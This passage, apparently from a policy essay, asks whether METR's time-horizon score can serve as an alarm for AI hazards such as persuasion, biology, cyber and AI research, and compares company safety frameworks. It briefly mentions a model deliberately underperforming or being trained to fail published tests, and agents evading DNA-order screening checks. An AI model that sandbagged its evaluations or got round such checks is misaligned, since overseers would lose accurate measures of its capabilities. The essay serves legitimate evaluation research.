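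Task length also doesn't distinguish good persuaders from bad ones, because an unpersuasive conversation takes as long as a persuasive one. No model became a skilled persuader when METR's time horizon for leading models passed 14 minutes in 2024.

An earlier experiment shows more directly that persuasion can improve while agentic skill doesn't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. They trained a second model on past conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

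In the same study, a tenfold increase in training compute added only about 1.6 points, so the small model gained as much from this method as it might have from nearly a hundredfold increase. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Larger models did somewhat better, so persuasion is related to general ability, but a developer or a malicious user can raise it separately. To do that, they need data on how people react. The AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 experiments, does not release most of the transcripts because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

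These experiments measure how much a model can influence strangers who have agreed to talk for money. Most of the effect also wears off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared within five months for both. The AI's remaining 1.5-point lead over humans could still matter in a close election, but only if the AI had talked to a large share of the voters.

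### Short jobs in large numbers

Reaching many people can be harmful even when no single message is very persuasive. METR doesn't count separable jobs as one long task, so writing a million fraudulent messages counts as a task of a few minutes.

The amount of this kind of harm depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. If one message in 10,000 deceives someone, a thousand messages will probably deceive nobody, while a million will deceive about 100 people. Cheaper text generation could lead to that increase without any change in the model, its success rate or its time horizon.

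Bengio and colleagues report that people already use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, and to make content for scams, fraud and blackmail. Individual cases are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Many of them need only an image or voice generator, which, like a genome model, has no agentic score. They also don't always require a large volume of content, since a single fake image may do lasting damage to its victim.

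Exposure may matter more than skill for political influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is to each of them. An evaluator interested in mass influence therefore needs to know how many real people a campaign reaches, which cannot be determined by testing a model in isolation. Records of fraud losses, reports to the police and platforms' data on fake accounts would be better evidence, although they arrive after some harm has occurred.

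### When agents join these routes

Defenders of a general indicator can reasonably reply to these examples that general skill might determine how severe the harms become, even if it didn't determine when they began. A chatbot that gives advice leaves the rest of the work to a person, but an agent could search for information, plan the work, operate specialised software and order services.

The evidence for this is strongest in biology work done on a computer. The AI Security Institute gave agents a routine biological design job that used to take specialists weeks. With search tools and scientific software, it might now take days, and the institute attributes the saving mainly to agentic abilities such as finding information in several sources. As of December 2025, though, models still had trouble completing the whole job, because they could find the parts but often failed to combine them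 correctly. A longer time horizon should reduce that kind of failure.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, more recently, agents beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, at laboratory automation and at evading the checks that suppliers make on DNA orders. The review also describes earlier systems that could plan and carry out physical experiments by themselves. If automated equipment does the bench work, a novice's clumsiness matters less, and the 2025 trial's result becomes a poorer guide.

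That trial also left out much of what an agent might contribute, because it didn't measure help with planning. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and didn't ask participants to join the separate tasks into one project. Someone acting alone would have to organise all of this over months.

Running a persuasion campaign likewise takes skills that a single conversation does not. To reach strangers, whether on its own initiative or for someone else, an AI has to get past the identity checks on messaging services, a skill similar to one in the self-replication tests. Because opinions drift back, a lasting effect might also require the AI to talk to the same people repeatedly and remember what each of them said. Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations with the public. They leave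 it to future work to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

So far, the evidence shows that agents speed up parts of these routes, but it doesn't yet show that harm grows with general skill once a route is open. Agents also can't make up for a late warning, because the older route, in which a person does the long work, stays open.

Researchers could test the reply by repeating the laboratory trial with three groups: one with only the internet, one with a chatbot, and one with an agent built on the same model and able to use scientific software. If the agent group did much better than the chatbot group, general skill would deserve more weight in biology. If those two groups did equally well, and both did better than the novices of 2025, the improvement would have come from better advice, and the time horizon would still be the wrong measure of it.

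## Setting alarm levels and deciding which tests to run

Evaluators can't run every hazard test on every version of every model, so even a general score that misses some routes to harm can help them decide what to test first. They can treat a low score as a reason to rule a risk out, or a high score as a reason to declare it present, but a score that is good for one use may be bad for the other.

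### Ruling a risk out and ruling it in

A low score on a skill test rules out a hazard only if the hazard can't arise without that skill. A high score shows that the hazard is present only if the skill is enough by itself, or if everything else the harm requires is already in place.

Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous in some domain, and that a general screen flags nine of those 10 along with 30 of the 90 safe ones. Only one of the 61 unflagged models is dangerous, so the chance of danger falls from 10% to 1.6% for a model that isn't flagged. Of the 39 flagged models, nine (23%) are dangerous. The screen gives good evidence that an unflagged model is safe, but most flagged models are safe too, so the sensible response to a flag is to run a hazard test.

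For a harm that needs little autonomy, the screen may not even rule out danger. If it flags only three of the 10 dangerous models, seven of the 67 unflagged models (10.4%) are dangerous, so the evaluator learns nothing useful from a low score.

A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. By February 2026, this was hard to show for AI research. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not that model crossed the threshold.

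### METR's one-hour bound

In its 2024 protocol, METR judged that if a model scored below one hour, each of four actions was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from autonomous systems: keeping the trained model, using it internally, releasing it, and building a successor with up to four times the effective compute. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

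The 0.1% is related to an illustrative limit of 1% over a company's lifetime. METR did not endorse the 1% figure and noted that most industries tolerate far less. It suggested that an evaluator who needs to be 95% sure that a model's score is below the score limit should rerun the tests until the result is clear, or else treat the model as above the limit. METR saw little benefit in requiring 99% certainty, because most of the doubt was about whether the score limit was in the right place.

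The leading models exceeded this bound within a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a horizon of one hour in February 2025. OpenAI's o1 had reached about 40 minutes two months earlier, which may already have been too close to the bound for an evaluator to be 95% sure the model was below it. The dates when models passed the bound are approximate because METR calculates today's 50% horizon differently from the protocol's score.

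METR's reassurance no longer applied to models that passed one hour, but passing one hour didn't show that the risk had risen above 0.1%. METR didn't interpret scores of two or 10 hours because it had no interpretation that it felt able to defend. A model above the one-hour bound needs a separate argument, such as the one METR made in November 2025 using a bound of 20 hours for two specific harms.

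The one-hour bound can still help with smaller and older models. GPT-4o's horizon of about six minutes would have to grow tenfold to reach it, so an evaluator could reasonably give such a model low priority for self-replication tests. A developer planning to publish the model's weights would first have to allow for what others could add through further training. The bound also does not cover the advice a model gives people, and the models that first beat biology PhD holders would have fallen well below it.

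### The horizon when companies acted

Since 2025, AI companies have strengthened safeguards several times because a model had reached, or might have reached, a danger threshold. If a single alarm level suited every hazard, METR's horizon should have been about the same each time. The last three columns show how many months before each decision an alarm would have sounded. Negative numbers mean the alarm would have sounded after the decision.

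| Decision | Date | METR horizon near that date | 1-hour alarm | 4-hour alarm | 8-hour alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3 | −6 | −9 |
| OpenAI's first "High" rating in biology | July 2025 | 1.5 hours (o3) to 3.6 hours (GPT-5) | 5 | −4 | −7 |
| OpenAI's first "High" rating in cyber | February 2026 | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 12 | 3 | 0 |
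| OpenAI's first "Critical" rating in cyber | September 2026 | No firm figure | 19 | 10 | 7 |

The horizon was seven times as long at the third decision as at the first, or nearly three doublings. Differences between the companies' policies can't explain all of that, because OpenAI gave biology and cyber the same "High" rating seven months apart, and the leading horizon at least tripled in between.

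Only the one-hour alarm would have preceded all four decisions. It would have left three months to prepare safeguards for the first, but sounded so long before the last that people might have stopped paying attention. Because it could sound only once, anyone relying on it after February 2025 would have had no further signal to separate the biology decisions from the cyber ones.

The decisions are an imperfect guide to when the hazards arrived, because the first three were precautionary. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 exceeded its biological threshold, and OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence for either of its "High" ratings. The companies acted because they could no longer rule out the danger. The laboratory trial with novices found no clear sign that mid-2025 models helped them much, so the biology decisions may have come well before the hazard. If so, the later alarms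 would not be as late as they appear.

OpenAI made a firmer judgement about GPT-6 Astra, but acted before it was certain. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical in cyber. Two weeks later, after further tests, *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI believed it was. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by the August announcement OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put many research jobs connected with Astra or cyber on hold until they met a tougher security standard. METR's horizon could hardly have guided these steps, because METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

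### A testing plan for forty versions

Suppose a company produces 40 model versions in a year and worries about four hazards: biological weapons, cyber attack, automated AI research and self-replication. Testing every version for every hazard would take 40 × 4 = 160 batteries, where a battery is the full set of tests for one hazard on one version.

The company could instead measure every version's time horizon and run the hazard tests only on versions above an alarm level. If 12 versions are above it, this takes 12 × 4 = 48 batteries. But one of the 28 unflagged versions is a small model that the company trained heavily on scientific papers. Its horizon is only 20 minutes, so the company doesn't test it for biology, and nobody notices that it has crossed the company's biological threshold.

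A better plan is to keep the screen for the other three hazards but test biology on every version, because biological knowledge can improve without a longer horizon. This takes 40 + (12 × 3) = 76 batteries and detects the crossing.

| Plan | Hazard batteries | Catches the biological crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Every hazard on every version | 160 | Yes |
| Every hazard on flagged versions only | 48 | No |
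| Biology on every version, the rest on flagged versions | 76 | Yes |

The company also has to pay for the screen. If measuring one horizon costs as much as c batteries, the last plan costs as much as 76 + 40c batteries, which is less than 160 if c is below 2.1. A full METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so the company might need a shorter set of tasks for screening.

The mixed plan saves less as models improve, because the screen flags more versions. If the screen costs as much as one battery, the plan costs 80 + 3F, where F is the number of flagged versions, and it saves nothing once F reaches 27. The company could raise the alarm level to flag fewer versions, but only if it had evidence that models scoring between the old level and the new one were safe.

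The mixed plan could still miss a version that is dangerous in one of the three screened domains. To find out how often this happens, the company could run the three remaining batteries on a random sample of unflagged versions. Sampling five would add 15 batteries, for a total of 91. If one of the 28 unflagged versions is dangerous, the sample has only an 18% chance of including it. Random checks are therefore a poor way to catch a particular model, but over several years they would show whether the screen works.

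Companies must also decide what counts as a separate version. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google treats versions as one model if their basic abilities come from the same main training run. That would reduce the number of test batteries, but it risks overlooking later gains. For example, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the original version never completed.

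### How late the alarm can be

A screen can also detect a crossing too late. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated what happens when evaluators can't afford the hardest tasks. He used METR's early trend, in which the length of tasks models can complete doubled about every seven months, to predict success rates at each task length from 2025 to 2030. From the same data, he estimated that a task twice as long costs about twice as much to run.

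Bova defined a full evaluation as one that covers everything from tasks the model completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. He spread the tasks evenly across doublings of length. If cost is proportional to length, his formula for the total simplifies to:

total cost = constant × (longest task − shortest task)

For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the tasks might range from 1 hour to 256 hours, which is eight doublings. An evaluator with half the money who drops the longest tasks first can still include tasks of about 128 hours, and loses only the top doubling. With a tenth of the money, the longest task is about 26 hours.

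Bova then compared two ways of deciding whether a model had passed a threshold of 2^20 seconds, or about 291 hours of human work. The first was METR's fitted curve. The second, meant to resemble ordinary practice, added up success rates and gave harder tasks more weight. This weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing late and was more likely to miss it entirely. A model can't earn points on tasks that the evaluator has dropped, so its score stays low however capable it is. The fitted curve didn't lag, because an evaluator can extend it beyond the longest task.

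The simulation is biased towards the fitted curve because the simulated models succeed and fail according to a curve of the same form. Bova also gave every simulated model the same slope, although he had found that the slopes of real models vary considerably. METR's wide interval for Claude Mythos Preview shows how much less certain the estimate is for a real model when there are too few long tasks. Bova's result is a good reason not to judge danger by the share of tasks passed, but it doesn't show that a cheap set of short tasks is enough.

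The time between tests adds another delay. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. If horizons double every four months, they grow 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six.

An evaluator can allow for these delays by converting them into doublings, as in the lead-time formula, and halving the horizon that the harm requires once for each doubling. Suppose the harm requires a 32-hour horizon, safeguards take six months to build, the company tests every three months, and each evaluation takes two weeks. The delays total 9.5 months, or about 2.4 doublings, so the alarm should be at about 6 hours. If the true requirement might be half the estimate, the alarm should be at 3 hours. Testing every six months instead of every three would lower it further, to less than 2 hours, and the screen would then flag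 many more models.

Companies have had trouble keeping such margins. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold margin in scale mentioned in its policy, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. Google now sets an "alert threshold" below each of its critical levels. According to Rijo, a model that reaches this threshold may reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, possibly before the next scheduled assessment. But the alert threshold is only slightly below the critical level, and at the current pace of progress a model could pass both between two assessments.

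### What happened to autonomy in the safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework listing the abilities it treats as dangerous. All three once tracked general autonomy as a separate category but have since dropped it or made it part of something else.

| Framework | Earlier use of general autonomy | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A test of tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours | One part of the threshold for misaligned AI |
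| OpenAI | One of four tracked categories in 2023 | A research category since 2025, and part of the "Critical" cyber threshold |
| Google DeepMind | A separate domain in 2024 | Part of the definition of which models the framework covers |
| EU code of practice | None (the code dates from 2025) | One of many abilities that can contribute to a systemic risk |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes autonomy in its threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. To meet the threshold, a system must have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", and people must rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. A long time horizon is therefore not enough, which makes sense because the danger depends on what the system can access.

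Anthropic's broadest alarm is now the speed of AI research, because faster research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. Models meet this threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also considers it met if AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at double the pace. Google has a similar threshold for research that AI has substantially accelerated, but the definition Rijo quotes doesn't include a number.

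Research speed covers many hazards at once, as a time horizon is supposed to, but it is slow to measure. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) examines the stock market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared the threshold met. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models, because it had not observed the doubling with current ones. A day earlier, it had tentatively placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below the threshold in that model's documentation. Anthropic also conceded that it had once recognised an acceleration only afterwards.

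METR calculated that the unredacted figures in Anthropic's August risk report implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before, just short of the twofold threshold. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. No test of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Because Anthropic had set its alarm at the danger level itself, it could act in time only by relying on a forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't identify the future models in its filing or state how much acceleration it expects from them.

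The remedy Anthropic suggests in its policy is to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. A time horizon could be one of them. METR's time horizon passed 8 hours in February 2026, and METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by 15 July, five months later.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked autonomy alongside cyber, persuasion and weapons of mass destruction. The April 2025 version replaced autonomy with AI self-improvement, stopped tracking persuasion, and moved long-range autonomy to a list of abilities that needed more research. Autonomy is still part of the "Critical" level in cyber, which OpenAI describes as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in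 August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there.

Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. Rijo reports that it combines misalignment and machine-learning research in a single domain and adds a lower "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. METR's tasks measure little of either. To count as a frontier model under the framework, a model must have agentic and reasoning abilities near or above those of Google's other models. Google therefore uses general skill much as the testing plan does, to decide which models need hazard tests. A small model with unusual biological knowledge could escape the framework, just as it could escape the testing plan.

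The European Union's AI Act first screens general-purpose models by computing power, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer can show that it complies with the Act by signing the code of practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that signatories must submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyber attack, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists autonomy, long-term planning and tool use among the abilities that can contribute to such risks, so evaluators have to consider general skills, but they must still assess each risk.

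Most frameworks are too vague to specify an alarm level in hours or any other unit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed 12 companies in 2025 and gave a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The review recommends paired rules: if a risk indicator reaches a stated value, the company must show that its safeguards have reached a stated strength, or else pause. A company has some reason to avoid such precision, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A violation is easier to prove when the framework states a number than when it uses a phrase such as "severe harm".

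### Gaming a published score

A company may want its model's published time horizon to be long, to impress customers and investors, or short, to avoid setting off an alarm. METR points out that developers usually train a model to be a helpful assistant, so it does badly on long independent tasks until someone works to bring out its ability. A company can therefore lower the score by doing little of this work, even if it doesn't know what the tasks are.

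For this reason, METR thought it more important to check the company's elicitation effort than to keep the tasks secret. Outside evaluators could do the elicitation themselves or review the company's account of it. A weaker option is for the company to declare publicly that it tried its best, in the hope that whistleblowers would expose a false claim. Secret tasks help mainly if a company has trained a model to fail the published ones specifically.

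A company can raise its score by training its models on work that closely resembles the test. The horizon then grows without a matching gain in skills such as attacking networks, and the alarm becomes less accurate even though nobody has cheated. The incentives to raise and lower the score partly offset each other, since a company that advertises a 12-hour horizon can't easily report three hours to a regulator. Unreleased models lack this protection because the company has no reason to advertise them.

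METR rejected a threshold based on whether a model ever succeeds at a task, partly because such a test is noisy and a company could rerun it until it got the result it wanted. Averaging results makes that harder but gives rare successes little weight.

Companies can also change the alarm level, or the test itself, as a model approaches that level. METR advised responding to a worrying score by building better tests, which gives companies a chance to make such changes. It warned that developers would face intense pressure to design the new tests to suit themselves, and asked for independent experts, and where possible the public, to examine any replacement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had already weakened without a clear justification.

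Weakening a commitment isn't always gaming. In February 2026, Anthropic separated the safeguards it would adopt alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, arguing that a single cautious company might lose influence to careless ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises a company won't follow, but warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse. An alarm level that a company would ignore also gives a false sense of protection. Giving someone outside the company the power to change the level would be safer.

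### Whether measuring general skill speeds it up

Another objection is that publishing general scores makes AI more dangerous by attracting investment. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's measurements and wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks. Critics compare METR's chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore called it a self-fulfilling prophecy because chip companies invested enough to keep up with it. AI companies could do the same with the horizon trend, even without training on METR's tasks. On this view, evaluators should concentrate on tests that reveal problems a company should fix, such as weak monitoring.

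METR first published the trend in March 2025, so publication can't have caused the growth before then, including the faster growth that began in 2024. It could have contributed since, but leading companies can already see from their own measurements that their models are improving. The objection is more convincing for outside investors, who don't have that data. But governments and safety researchers often lack it too, and METR's finding of low risk in November 2025 depended on the published trend.

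Withholding information also has drawbacks. Anthropic redacted the causes of its research speed-up partly to avoid helping others go faster. McCandlish also cited commercial sensitivity and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts of future models' scores. Outsiders therefore can't assess the kind of evidence Anthropic relied on when it declared that it had met the threshold.

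A score helps competitors much less than an account of how a company achieved it, so there is less reason to keep scores secret. Evaluators who still worry about investors could announce only whether a model has passed each alarm level and give the exact horizon to regulators. This would withhold the smooth curve from investors, but also from everyone else who uses it to estimate how soon models will reach the next level.
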